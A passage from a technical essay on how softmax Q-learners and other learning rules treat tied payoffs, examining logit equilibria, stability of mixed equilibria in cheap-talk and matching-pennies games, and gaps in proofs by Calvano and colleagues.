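Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row gets 9q from Up and 1 − q from Down, so Row is indifferent when q = 0.1. Column gets 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Column is indifferent when p = 0.5. In the only Nash equilibrium, Column plays Left one time in ten even though Left and Right give it the same expected payoff.

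The conditions for a logit equilibrium are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (10q − 1) / temperature

ln(q / (1 − q)) = (1 − 2p) / temperature

and solving them at several temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Probability of Up | Probability of Left | Row's gain from Up over Down | Column's gain from Right over Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | 2.13 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.117 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
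| 0.05 | 0.555 | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.100 | 0.0004 | 0.022 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.05, Column plays Right about nine times as often as Left, which requires Right's expected payoff to be about 0.11 higher than Left's. This difference arises because Row plays Up slightly more than half the time. As the temperature falls, a smaller difference is enough, so Row's probability of playing Up moves closer to one half while Column's odds stay close to 9 to 1, as in the middle row of the first table.

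Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, calculated logit equilibria for a version in which Row's large payoff is 4, so that the Nash equilibrium has Up at 0.5 and Left at 0.2. He measured payoffs in US cents. The probabilities of Up and Left are 0.608 and 0.411 at a temperature of 0.67 cents, and 0.614 and 0.301 at 0.30 cents. At about a millionth of a cent, they match the Nash equilibrium to six decimal places.

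Learners can also reach this equilibrium. Suppose Row and Column both keep Q-values, and all four values move continuously towards the current payoffs at the same rate. Let u be the amount by which the difference between Row's Q-values (Up minus Down) exceeds its value at the rest point, and let v be the same for Column (Left minus Right). Near the rest point at a temperature of 0.05,

rate of change of u = −u + 18.2v

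rate of change of v = −v − 9.9u

The first term in each equation pulls the error back to zero. The other terms have opposite signs, so they make the two errors cycle. If Row plays Up too often, Column moves to Right, which makes Up less attractive, so Row moves to Down, and Column then returns to Left. The eigenvalues are −1 ± 13.4i. Their real part is negative, so play spirals inwards, and each full turn removes about 37% of the remaining distance. Because the inward pull has the same strength everywhere, no closed cycle can exist, and play converges from any starting point.

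In discrete time, play spirals inwards only if the steps are small. If each update covers a fraction s of the distance to the current payoffs, s must be below about 0.011 at this temperature, and roughly a hundred times smaller at a temperature ten times lower. If the players move fully to their softmax responses in every round, play spirals outwards at any temperature below about 0.6.

*Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (2013) likewise reports that, in games whose only equilibrium is mixed, repeated logit responses become unstable once players are sensitive enough to payoffs. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) treats this instability as a limit on how precise players can become. It calls the highest precision up to which the response process remains stable the barrier to learning. The instability also affects computation, so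 Turocy warns against finding logit equilibria by repeated responses and instead follows the solution gradually as the temperature changes.

At a fixed temperature, a learner's steps eventually become small enough if its learning rate shrinks over time, as the theory in the first section requires.

### Example D: a middle state that mixes

Matching pennies has two learners, while the cheap-talk model has one learner and a receiver who responds exactly. Example D shows that unequal mixing can survive in the cheap-talk model too. The example has the same structure as the knife-edge equilibrium in the first section, with a slightly larger bias.

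The states are 0, 1/2 and 1, the bias is 0.05, and there are two messages. State 0 sends L, state 1 sends H, and the middle state sends L with probability λ. The receiver's replies are

reply to L = 0.5λ / (1 + λ)

reply to H = (1.5 − 0.5λ) / (2 − λ)

In the middle state the sender wants a reply of 0.55. It is indifferent between the messages when their replies are equally far from 0.55 on either side, so the replies must add up to 1.1. This condition simplifies to λ² + 9λ − 7 = 0, which gives λ = 0.720. The replies are then 0.209 and 0.891, each 0.341 from 0.55. In states 0 and 1, the sender prefers that state's own message by a wide margin.

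A softmax learner would send L half the time if the payoffs were exactly equal, so D fails the first check. But if λ increases slightly, so that the middle state sends L more often, the reply to L rises towards 0.55 and the reply to H moves further above 0.55. L then has a higher payoff than H, which a softmax learner needs in order to send L more than half the time, as D requires.

At a rest point,

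payoff of L − payoff of H = temperature × ln(λ / (1 − λ))

Near λ = 0.720, raising λ by 0.01 raises the left-hand side by about 0.0032. The odds there are 2.57 to 1, so the right-hand side is about 0.945 × temperature. The rest point is therefore above 0.720 by about 2.9 times the temperature. The exact solution is λ = 0.754 at a temperature of 0.01, where L's payoff exceeds H's by 0.0112. At a temperature of 0.001, it is λ = 0.723, and the payoff difference is 0.00096. As the temperature approaches zero, λ approaches 0.720 and the payoffs become equal, but the probabilities remain unequal.

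Uniform exploration makes little difference. With ε = 0.01, the sender in the middle state is indifferent when it sends L with a total probability of 0.722, compared with 0.720 without exploration.

The example uses only two messages, but the model of Calvano and colleagues has as many messages as states. If a third message were unused, receivers would answer it with 0.5, and a sender in the middle state would prefer it to both L and H. The example still works if the third message is a synonym of L. A sender in state 0 then uses the two versions of L equally often, and a sender in the middle state uses each with probability 0.360 and H with probability 0.280. All three messages give the middle-state sender the same payoff at this equilibrium, and softmax rest points still approach it. At a temperature of 0.01, the middle-state sender uses the two versions of L with a combined probability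 of 0.729. The synonyms are equally likely, as expected from the first check, while H is less likely than either.

This shows only that a softmax learner can rest near D. It does not stay there after a small disturbance, for reasons given in the third check.

### Which equilibria pass

The examples suggest a test that doesn't require solving for rest points at every temperature.

1. Find the tied actions of every player in every state, and the probability that the equilibrium gives to each. Leave all other probabilities alone.
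2. Change the probabilities of the tied actions slightly and work out the payoffs again. A probability of 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.
3. See whether some small change makes every tied action that needs a higher probability pay more than its rivals, with gaps of temperature × ln(odds) at all the ties simultaneously.

The check leaves the other probabilities alone because they hardly move. If an action is worse by 0.3, its odds at a temperature of 0.01 are exp(−30), or about one in ten trillion. Mistakes that rare cannot create the required gap, which is proportional to the temperature.

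With a single tie and a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the test only requires that the payoff gap change with that probability, because the probability can move either way. D passes for this reason. In matching pennies, each player's payoff gap changes with the other player's probability, and both probabilities can adjust together.

Examples A, B and C fail because, as the first check showed, no small change in the probabilities gives the payoff gaps the right signs.

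Calvano and colleagues use this kind of reasoning in their proof about border states like the one in Example A. The border state's probability solves an equation that includes the temperature, and they track that solution as the temperature falls, without assuming that the border state splits evenly.

### One mixer in the minority game

Logit equilibria do rule out some equilibria because the players in them mix at the wrong odds. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, studied the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two identical options and each prefers the less crowded one. Drivers choosing between two equally good roads face this kind of choice.

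With three players, payoffs can be scaled so that a player's gain from road A over road B is

1 − (sum of the other two players' probabilities of taking A)

In one equilibrium, every player chooses each road with probability 1/2. In the others, one player takes A, another takes B, and the third does anything. The third player is indifferent because either road becomes crowded when they join it, and neither of the first two can gain by switching roads, whatever the third does.

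Kets and Voorneveld prove that logit equilibria can approach only three kinds of equilibrium: those where all three players mix evenly, those where exactly one player mixes and does so evenly, and those where nobody mixes. An equilibrium where the third player takes A with probability 0.7, for example, is not a limit of logit equilibria.

At a temperature of 0.05, the third player chooses A with probability 0.7 only if A's payoff is 0.042 higher than B's. A gap can come only from the other two players' mistakes. The first player prefers A by 0.3 and chooses B by mistake with probability about 0.0025. The second player makes even fewer mistakes, so the actual gap is about 0.0025, which has the right sign but is far too small. At a temperature of 0.01, the required gap is 0.0085 and the actual gap is about 10⁻¹³. The actual gap shrinks much faster than the temperature, as in the top row of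 the first table, so the third player's odds become even.

The equilibria without mixing also contain ties. Suppose players 1 and 2 take A and player 3 takes B. Players 1 and 2 are each indifferent, because either road would have one other driver on it. This equilibrium is still a limit of logit equilibria, because A becomes better for player 1 whenever player 2 mistakenly takes B, and vice versa. At a temperature of 0.01, each of them takes A with probability 0.966, and the other's error rate of 0.034 creates exactly the payoff gap that produces those odds. At 0.001, the probability is 0.995. So as the temperature falls, players who are indifferent at the equilibrium itself come to choose one action almost always.

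The even split of a lone mixer also depends on how one counts the actions. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, points out that giving an action a second name changes logit equilibria, though nothing of substance has changed. If road A appears under two names on the third driver's list, softmax gives each of the three entries probability 1/3, so the driver takes A two thirds of the time. The 2-to-1 odds would then survive, and the even split would drop out.

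A very small change in the payoffs can have a similar effect. If the third player receives a bonus of temperature × ln(7/3) for road A, the softmax odds become 7 to 3, and at a temperature of 0.01 this bonus is only 0.0085. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) proves more generally that, at a low enough temperature, every Nash equilibrium of a game lies close to a logit equilibrium of some game with nearly the same payoffs. The exact payoffs of the minority game therefore rule out a lone mixer at 0.7, but an observer who knew the payoffs only approximately could not rule it out.

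### Why following the temperature down does not choose the equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey also show that in generic games (almost all games, if payoffs are picked at random), logit equilibrium selects a single Nash equilibrium. A path of logit equilibria leads to it from a very high temperature, where everyone chooses uniformly. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) uses this path to compute equilibria by lowering the temperature in stages. Even in generic games, staying on the path can require temporarily raising the temperature.

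The second check tests only whether *some* sequence of rest points approaches the equilibrium as the temperature falls. The stability analysis covers where learning goes. For cheap talk, following the path of rest points from the highest temperature to the lowest would give the wrong answer about which equilibrium a softmax learner finds as its temperature declines. Messages have no direct effect on payoffs, so cheap-talk games have built-in ties and are not generic. Uniform babbling is a rest point at every temperature, so the path can stay there throughout. Yet Calvano and colleagues find that learners with aligned interests move away from babbling.

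### What this means for the claim

The statement in *The Algorithmic Advantage* about actions with the same continuation payoff holds exactly at a fixed temperature, but it does not imply that unequal mixing disappears as the temperature goes to zero. The rest points near D have no tied messages at any positive temperature, so the statement does not apply to them. Yet the policies they approach mix over tied messages at odds of 2.57 to 1. The stronger claim that limiting policies cannot mix unequally over messages with the same payoff is therefore false for limits of rest points.

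It could still be true of the policies that learning reaches, but showing this requires proving that rest points like the one near D are unstable. The appendix by Calvano and colleagues contains an instability result for policies in which a state mixes over messages. The proof assumes that the mixing is even and that all the states in a pool send the same set of messages. D meets neither assumption, because the middle state mixes unequally and shares L with state 0, which does not send H. Their main theorems don't cover D either, because one requires a bias of zero and the other requires a bias above 1/(2(K − 1)), which is 0.25 with three states. Excluding D therefore requires a separate stability calculation that allows for unequal mixing.

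## Third check: does the learner return after a small disturbance?

A softmax learner can rest near Example D, where the middle state sends L about 2.6 times as often as H. The third check is whether the learner returns there after noisy payoffs disturb its Q-values.

### From noisy updates to a differential equation

When the learning rate is small, the policy hardly changes over hundreds of rounds, so the noise in those rounds mostly cancels out and the Q-values change by close to their average amount. Calvano and colleagues can therefore replace the noisy process with the differential equation from the first check, in which every Q-value moves towards the payoff its message currently earns.

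Time in the equation is the running sum of the learning rates. With a learning rate of 1/n on the n-th trial, the first thousand trials take 7.5 units of time and the next 999,000 take only 6.9. The sum of the learning rates must be infinite, so that time in the equation grows without limit, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the remaining noise has less and less effect.

Close to a rest point, the equation is almost linear, and small errors in the Q-values grow or shrink at constant rates. If some combination of errors grows, the rest point is linearly unstable. Without noise in its payoffs, a learner that starts at uniform babbling with exactly the right Q-values stays there even if that point is unstable, because every payoff equals the Q-value it updates. Noisy payoffs push the Q-values slightly in every direction, including the one in which errors grow.

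Calvano and colleagues use a general theorem by Benaïm and Faure to conclude that learning with noisy payoffs has zero probability of ending at a linearly unstable rest point. Conversely, they state that if the Q-values return to a rest point from every nearby point, learning has a positive, though possibly small, probability of ending there, whatever policy it starts from.

### Why the learner leaves Example D

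In Example D, the learner mixes messages only in the middle state, and the second check showed that L yields a higher payoff when the learner sends it more often in that state. This makes a rest point possible, but it also means that a learner that sends L slightly more often than at the rest point will come to send it even more.

At a temperature of 0.01, L has probability 0.754 at the rest point, and its Q-value is 0.0112 above H's. Suppose noise widens this gap by 0.002, to 0.0132. The probability of L rises to 0.789, which makes L's payoff 0.023 higher than H's. The Q-values move towards the payoffs, so the gap between the Q-values widens further. If noise instead narrows the gap to 0.0092, the probability of L falls to 0.715. H's payoff is then slightly higher than L's, and the learner drifts towards H.

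The general condition follows from the same two steps. Let q be the probability of L in the middle state. Under softmax, a small change in the difference between the two Q-values changes q by q(1 − q)/temperature times as much. The payoff gap then changes by its slope, meaning its rate of change with q, times the change in q. The disturbance grows if the payoff gap moves further than the Q-values did:

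q(1 − q) × slope of the payoff gap > temperature

At D, q is 0.720 and the slope is 0.323, so the left-hand side is about 0.065. It is 0.062 at the rest point for a temperature of 0.01, so a disturbance to the Q-values there produces a change in payoffs 6.2 times as large. The two entries may adjust at different speeds, because the learner tries L more often than H, but this cannot turn growth into decay. (The linear system for the two entries has a negative determinant at any pair of speeds, which means that one combination of errors grows.)

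As the temperature rises, the rest point moves towards more frequent use of L. It disappears at a temperature of about 0.030, where it merges with a stable rest point at which L is sent in the middle state more than nine times in ten. It is unstable at every lower temperature, so it does not become stable at 0.065.

A learner that leaves D ends near one of two equilibria without ties. In one, the middle state shares a message with state 0, and in the other, it shares a message with state 1. In both cases, the receiver's average loss falls from 0.053 to 0.042, and the sender's loss falls by the same amount. Making the third message a synonym of L doesn't make D stable, because a disturbance that raises both versions of L together grows under the same condition.

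This kind of instability is not special to D. Take any equilibrium in which one border state x mixes between two messages with different replies, a lower one a and a higher one c, each at distance δ from what the sender wants in that state. Let n(a) be the sum, over all states, of the probability of sending the first message, and let n(c) be the same for the second. Without exploration, the slope is

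2δ × [(x − a)/n(a) + (c − x)/n(c)]

Only states up to x send the first message, so a cannot exceed x. Only states from x upwards send the second, so c cannot be below x. Neither term is negative and at least one is positive, so the equilibrium is unstable at low enough temperatures. If several border states mix and there are no synonyms, each adds a positive amount to the sum of the growth rates, so some disturbance still grows.

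The learner therefore can't sustain the unequal mixing in D, but for a different reason than the one Calvano and colleagues give in their remark. The instability doesn't depend on how uneven the odds are, since a border state that split its messages evenly would also be unstable.

### Synonyms in a pool

Lemma 1 in Calvano and colleagues covers a different kind of mixing, in which the sender mixes equally over the same synonyms in every state of a pool. In the simplest case there are two synonyms, and the receiver replies to both with the pool's average state E. Suppose noise makes the sender's Q-value for the first synonym exceed that for the second by c(x − E) in each state x of the pool, where c is small and positive. The sender now favours the first synonym in the higher states and the second in the lower states.

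If V is the variance of the state within the pool, the reply to the first synonym rises by cV/(2 × temperature) and the reply to the second falls by the same amount. In state x, the first synonym then earns

(2V / temperature) × c(x − E)

more than the second. This is the original disturbance multiplied by 2V/temperature, so it grows whenever the variance exceeds half the temperature. The condition is the same for any number of synonyms. A bias changes the form of the growing disturbance but leaves the condition alone, provided that V is positive.

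In babbling, the pool contains every state. With five states from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.125, so babbling is unstable at any temperature below 0.25. At a temperature of 0.01, the multiplier is 25. For example, suppose noise raises the Q-value of one message by 0.0005 in state 1 and 0.00025 in state 0.75, and lowers it by the same amounts in states 0 and 0.25. The receiver now replies 0.51 to this message and 0.4975 to the others. In state 1, the sender's payoff is −0.2401 from this message and −0.2525 from the others. This gap of 0.0124 is about 25 times the 0.0005 difference in Q-values that produced it.

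Babbling is stable above a temperature of 0.25. A learner whose temperature starts high and falls slowly may therefore settle at babbling first and leave once the temperature drops below 0.25. This is why following rest points down from a high temperature, as in the second check, gives the wrong answer here.

Example B, the pattern that separated the extreme states from the rest, turned into babbling under the first check. Its states, 0 to 4, have a variance of 2, so babbling is unstable below temperature 4. Low states then come to use mainly one message and high states the other. State 2 could split evenly between them, with replies of 0.8 and 3.2, and by symmetry this split is a rest point at every temperature. But q(1 − q) times the slope is 0.58, so below that temperature state 2 joins one side. The average loss falls from 2 under babbling to 0.5.

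The sender in Example C, whose payoff depends only on the reply, does stay at babbling at all temperatures. If noise makes one message slightly informative, the payoff from sending it changes by the same amount in every state. The sender's preference for that message therefore becomes the same in every state too, and the message loses its information again.

As noted in the second check, Lemma 1 doesn't cover D because it assumes even mixing, and the paper's main theorems don't cover D either. The border-state calculation is therefore the only argument against D.

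### Why the middle state can keep its synonyms

If a pool contains a single state, V is zero, and the first-order calculation gives no growth at all. What remains is a smaller effect of exploration. Suppose a state x has several messages to itself and sends one of them with probability p. A receiver who knows that some messages are exploratory replies with

x + ε(1/2 − x) / ((1 − ε)p + ε)

The reply is pulled towards 1/2, and the pull is stronger for rarer messages. If the sender wants a reply of x, a message it sends slightly more often gets a reply slightly closer to x, which gives the sender a higher payoff and a reason to send that message even more often. With N synonyms and a small exploration rate ε, the disturbance grows if the temperature is below roughly 2N²ε²(x − 1/2)².

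For the middle state, x is 1/2 and this threshold is zero. The receiver replies 1/2 however the sender divides its messages, so the synonyms always have equal payoffs, and softmax returns the learner to an even split after any disturbance and keeps it there.

For any other single state, the instability is proportional to ε squared. Calvano and colleagues therefore assume that the temperature vanishes faster than exploration squared. This assumption is restrictive. For two synonyms at state 0 and ε = 0.001, the temperature would have to be below 0.000002, but the simulations use 0.0001.

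With five states and no bias, one pattern pools the states as {0}, {0.25, 0.5} and {0.75, 1}, with three messages for the first pool and one for each of the other two. This pattern is stable at the simulation settings, although the middle state, 0.5, shares its message with 0.25. It is unstable under the paper's assumption, because state 0 would come to favour one of its three messages, and the other two would be sent only through exploration. Receivers would reply to those two with about 1/2, so the middle state would start to send them.

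### What can be learned when interests are aligned

Theorem 2 in Calvano and colleagues describes all the equilibria that a softmax learner can reach when the bias is zero. For a small enough temperature and exploration rate, learning ends near a given equilibrium with positive probability exactly when the equilibrium has three properties:

- Its pools are connected, with no holes.
- The middle state shares no message with any other state.
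- The sizes of neighbouring pools differ by at most one.

The first check explained the first and third conditions. The second follows from counting messages. There are as many messages as states, so if the middle state shares a message, there are fewer pools than messages, which leaves at least one spare. If the sender never deliberately uses the spare message, receivers reply to it with 1/2, which is the ideal reply for the middle state, and the learner starts sending it in that state. If some pool uses the spare message as a synonym, the equilibrium is unstable by Lemma 1. When the middle state has a pool to itself, it can use all the spare messages without upsetting the equilibrium.

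The proof shows that these conditions are also sufficient by measuring how strongly a change in Q-values affects payoffs near such an equilibrium. Outside the middle state, one message pays more than any other by a fixed amount, so at a low temperature a small change in Q-values hardly affects the policy. The replies and payoffs then hardly change either, and the Q-values move back towards nearly fixed targets.

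With five states, the conditions leave four patterns. In each, the middle state stands alone, and the two states on each side are either separate or pooled. All four patterns, including full revelation, can be learned from any starting policy.

Full revelation depends on exploration being rare. If every state has its own message, receivers reply to the message for state x with x + ε(1/2 − x). A sender in the second-lowest state then gets a reply that is too high, and does better with the lowest state's message once ε exceeds h/(1 − h), where h is the distance between neighbouring states. This threshold is 0.053 for 21 states and 0.33 for five. A learner that explores heavily at first can form pools near the ends of the range. Those pools are still an equilibrium when exploration becomes rare, and the learner can remain at them.

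Theorem 3 uses the three conditions to derive a lower bound on how informative the messages are. Calvano and colleagues measure informativeness by the share of the state's variance that the messages remove, so babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1. If learning converges to a single policy, that policy's score is at or above a minimum that depends only on the number of states, and learning can end at that minimum with positive probability. The theorem does not prove that learning must converge.

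For 21 states, the floor is easy to check. There are ten states on each side of the middle. Large pools lose the most information, but pool sizes can grow by at most one at each step outwards from the single middle state. A pool of five would therefore need pools of 2, 3 and 4 before it, which adds up to 14 states on one side, so the largest possible pool has four. The worst arrangement on each side is 1, 2, 3 and 4, counting outwards.

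Neighbouring states are 0.05 apart, and a pool of N states has variance (N² − 1)/12 × 0.05². Each pool's share of the remaining variance is this figure times N/21:

| Pool size | N(N² − 1)/12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 |

The right-hand column adds up to 7.5 for one side and 15 for both. Dividing 15 by 21 and multiplying by 0.0025 gives a remaining variance of 0.00179. The variance of the state is 0.0917, so the messages remove 98.05% of it, which matches the floor of 0.980 that Calvano and colleagues report. With five states, the same calculation gives a floor of 0.9.

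The floor rises towards 1 as the number of states K grows. The largest pool contains about √K states, so it covers a length of the interval proportional to 1/√K. Its variance is proportional to the square of that length, or 1/K.

### What happens under a larger bias

Theorem 4 states that when the bias exceeds 1/(2(K − 1)), half the distance between neighbouring states, learning has zero probability of ending near an equilibrium. Under Theorem 1, learning can converge only to a policy near an equilibrium, so together the two theorems would imply that the policy keeps changing forever.

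Calvano and colleagues begin their proof by noting that full revelation is no longer an equilibrium, so some messages are left over. They then consider three cases.

1. If the states of some pool mix over several messages, the equilibrium is unstable by Lemma 1.
2. If the policy is pure, some messages are unused and receivers reply to them with about 1/2. A sender whose state is close to 1/2 minus the bias wants just that reply, so it deviates.
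3. If that sender is exactly indifferent between the unused messages and its own, the learner must mix equally over all of them, and the equilibrium is again unstable by Lemma 1.

The third case assumes that ties lead to equal mixing. This holds for babbling, because every message gets a reply of 1/2 and all the ties are exact. It also holds for any other pool whose average state is 1/2. The second check showed that equal mixing does not follow when the tie is between two different replies. But such ties matter little, because they occur only at a finite number of bias values.

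The first case has a more serious problem. The proof claims that above the threshold every state must share its message with another. But the first section gave an equilibrium with five states and a bias of 0.2, above the threshold of 0.125, in which state 0 had its own message and the other four states shared one. If state 0 sends four of the five messages equally often and the other states share the fifth, every message is used.

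This equilibrium appears to be stable. In state 0 the sender's ideal reply is 0.2, and with ε = 0.01 the replies to its four messages are all 0.019. If noise raises the probability of one message from 0.25 to 0.34 and lowers the others to 0.22, the reply to the frequent message falls to 0.014 and the replies to the rarer ones rise to 0.022. The replies to the rarer messages are then closer to 0.2, so those messages have a payoff 0.0027 higher and the learner returns to an even split. In every state, the messages from the other group have a clearly lower payoff.

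The proof of Lemma 1 misses this because it omits the bias when calculating how replies affect the sender's payoff. The omission doesn't matter for a pool with several states, because the terms containing the bias cancel, but for state 0 alone it reverses the direction of the feedback. If the calculation with the bias included is right, the converse result on stable rest points implies that learning ends at this equilibrium with positive probability, and Theorem 4 needs an extra condition to exclude it.

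That condition holds in the cases the paper simulates. Above the threshold, each pool must be larger than the one below it, so only the lowest state can be in a pool by itself. With 21 states and a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, this doesn't happen in any equilibrium without ties, so the rest of the argument applies. A bias of 0.24 would be a useful test. State 0 would then prefer its own message to one shared by the other 20 states, and those states would prefer the shared message, so learning should sometimes converge.

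### Mixed equilibria in other games

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) summarizes earlier work on several learning rules in which players respond only to their own payoffs. Under those rules, players reliably return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance if and only if it is strict, meaning that no player has an equally good alternative.

In the cheap-talk model, the learner can return even to an equilibrium that is not strict, such as one in which the middle state divides its probability among spare messages. This happens because the ties between those messages don't affect any reply, and softmax pulls tied messages back to equal probabilities.

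So and Ma ask which mixed equilibria meet a weaker requirement, that players who start nearby remain nearby. They examine how each player's incentives change with the other players' probabilities. In an ordinary game, a player's own probabilities don't affect which of their actions has the higher payoff. The growth rates of small disturbances under simple payoff-seeking rules therefore sum to zero, so if one disturbance shrinks, another must grow. To avoid growth, every disturbance must cycle at a constant size. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if this holds however the players weight their possible improvements.

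In the asymmetric matching pennies game from the second check, raising the probability of Left makes Up more attractive to Row (a rate of 10), and raising the probability of Up makes Left less attractive to Column (a rate of −2). The growth rates are the square roots of the product of these two rates, −20, so they are imaginary. Changing the weights cannot change the sign of the product. If both effects had the same sign, as at the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, the growth rates would be real and one of them would be positive.

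Next, So and Ma add smoothing, of which softmax is the standard example. If every point around a mixed equilibrium satisfies the condition, smoothing turns the cycles into inward spirals, provided players change their strategies in small enough steps. At low temperatures, the largest step their theorem allows is proportional to the square of the temperature. If the equilibrium itself fails the condition, some smoothed rules move away from it at low temperatures, whatever the step size.

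They also prove that a mixed equilibrium in a uniformly stable region is collectively rational in a limited sense. If we remove the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence, no small joint change in strategy makes everyone better off. Their theorem does not cover a receiver who replies instantly to the sender's policy, but D fits the pattern, since both players gain when the learner leaves D.

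*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* reaches a more pessimistic result because its players switch fully to the logit response to the previous round's probabilities in every round. Near an isolated mixed equilibrium, a small disturbance in any direction changes some payoff difference by at least a fixed multiple of the disturbance's size. The logit rule divides that change by the temperature, so at a low enough temperature the response is further from the rest point than the disturbance was.

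In almost all games without a pure equilibrium, players therefore reach the barrier to learning described under the second check before they get close to Nash play. The exceptions are games where uniform mixing is itself an equilibrium. Precision stops rising in those games too, but the players are at the equilibrium from the start.

The 2 × 2 stability condition in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* requires the product of the two players' sensitivities to each other to be between −1 and 1. The product's sign therefore doesn't affect stability under full steps, although it matters when players adjust gradually. In the paper's tennis game, the only equilibrium is mixed, and the response process becomes unstable when the temperature falls below about 0.27, with each player's highest payoff scaled to 1. But the product is negative, as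 in matching pennies, so players who adjusted gradually would spiral in towards the equilibrium.

Small steps make matching pennies stable, as the second check showed, but they do not make D stable. At a temperature of 0.01, a full response near D multiplies the disturbance by 6.2 without changing its direction. A learner that moves only a fraction s of the way to its new response multiplies the disturbance by 1 + 5.2s. This is greater than 1 for every positive s, so a slower learner would still leave D.

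## Fourth check: how does this learning rule treat equal payoffs?

The first three checks assume a learner with a table of Q-values and a softmax policy. Many other trial-and-error learning rules don't give equally good actions equal probabilities, so one of them may reach an equilibrium that a softmax learner cannot stay at.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, a 2022 analysis of learning algorithms in games, describes a learner by a set of numbers, one for each action, which it updates from payoffs, and a policy that turns these numbers into probabilities. Both parts affect how the learner treats equal payoffs. A softmax learner's numbers are Q-values, which are averages of past payoffs, so their starting values eventually stop mattering. Suppose three actions pay 1, 1 and 0, and a learner begins by choosing them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A softmax learner's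 Q-values end at 1, 1 and 0, and at a temperature of 0.1 it then chooses each of the first two actions with a probability of almost exactly 0.5, while other rules end at different probabilities.

### Rules that add payoffs up

The multiplicative weights rule gives each action a weight and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After every round it updates all of them:

new weight of a = old weight of a × exp(η × payoff of a)

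The step size η sets how fast the weights grow. With η = 0.1, the first two weights in the example grow 148-fold in 50 rounds, while the third doesn't change. The probabilities are then 0.666, 0.333 and 0.0007, and they approach 2/3, 1/3 and 0 with more rounds. The two good actions keep their starting ratio of 2 to 1 throughout.

This rule is also a softmax, but over the sum of past payoffs instead of their average. When two messages earn equal payoffs, their sums grow by equal amounts, so the initial difference between the sums never disappears.

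Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, is the continuous version:

rate of change of p(a) = p(a) × (payoff of a − average payoff)

The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between the actions' payoffs, so the ratio stays constant while the payoffs are equal.

Multiplicative weights needs the payoff of every action in every round. Exp3 is a related rule for learners that observe only the payoff of the action they took. It divides that payoff by the action's probability, so an action with probability 0.1 is updated only one time in ten, but with its payoff multiplied by ten. Tied actions therefore gain equally on average, but the ratio of their probabilities drifts randomly and nothing brings it back to even. Calvano and colleagues remark in a footnote that Q-learning in their setting is equivalent to a version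 of Exp3. For the standard form of Exp3, that equivalence doesn't extend to ties.

The reinforcement rule of Roth and Erev works like drawing balls from an urn. The learner draws a ball at random, takes the action it stands for, and adds balls for that action in proportion to the payoff. If two actions start with one ball each and both pay 1, the sequence first, first, second has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders are equally likely, so the first action is drawn twice and the second once with probability 1/4. The other three totals also have probability 1/4 each. Every split is equally likely after any number of rounds, and after many rounds about one run in five has more than 90% of the balls on one action.

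If the urn starts with 6, 3 and 1 balls for actions with payoffs of 1, 1 and 0, the first action's eventual share averages 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The second action ends up ahead of the first in about one run in seven, so the urn keeps the ratio only on average over many runs.

### Keeping a ratio is not the same as restoring it

In Example C, where the adviser's payoff does not depend on the state, a replicator sender can rest at the informative equilibrium but a softmax learner cannot. At that equilibrium, the sender uses H with probability 0.4 in state 0 and 0.933 in state 1, and earns 0.09. The replicator sender can stay there because replicator dynamics leave its probabilities unchanged when its messages earn equal payoffs.

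If a shock raises the odds of H by the same factor in both states, both replies fall. The reply to H moves closer to 0.4 and the reply to L moves further from it. H then has a lower payoff than L, so the odds of H fall back.

But suppose the shock multiplies the odds of H by 1.1 in state 1 only. The payoff gap between the messages is the same in both states, so learning changes both odds by the same factor and cannot undo a shock to only one of them. The sender settles at a neighbouring equilibrium, where it uses H with probabilities 0.390 and 0.937 and earns 0.094. Further shocks would move it along the whole range of equilibria.

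Example D does worse because the feedback described under the third check drives the sender in the middle state away from the equilibrium. The sender can rest exactly there, but a disturbance grows at a rate of 0.065 per unit of time.

A learning rule that preserves the ratios between the probabilities of equally good options can let an equilibrium pass the first check without making it stable, because nothing restores those ratios after a shock. In asymmetric matching pennies, two players who follow replicator dynamics orbit the equilibrium forever, and a shock moves them to a different orbit.

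Changing the rule cannot make every equilibrium reachable either. So and Ma cite a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that when players don't know each other's payoffs, no learning rule can both converge to every Nash equilibrium and recover from small disturbances.

### Policy gradient

A policy-gradient learner keeps a score for each action, chooses by softmax over the scores, and moves the scores in whatever direction raises its expected reward fastest. For a single choice this gives

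rate of change of the score of a = p(a) × (reward of a − average reward)

The extra factor p(a) matters, because a more common action gets a larger update. If a and b both pay r, the logarithm of their ratio changes at the rate

(p(a) − p(b)) × (r − average reward)

In the running example, the average reward starts at 0.9, so the initial rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The more common of the two good actions increases its lead over the other as long as the learner still sometimes takes the bad one.

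With exact updates, the odds between the two good actions keep rising even after the bad action has nearly gone, because it disappears too slowly. Its probability eventually falls like 1/(2t), where t is time, and the sum of such terms grows without limit. The odds rise from 2 to 1 at the start to 4 to 1 at time 60, 10 to 1 at about 540 and 100 to 1 at about 60,000, and the policy approaches probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

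*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a standard convergence analysis, doesn't determine how probability is split among several optimal actions. Its proof tracks only the sum of their probabilities.

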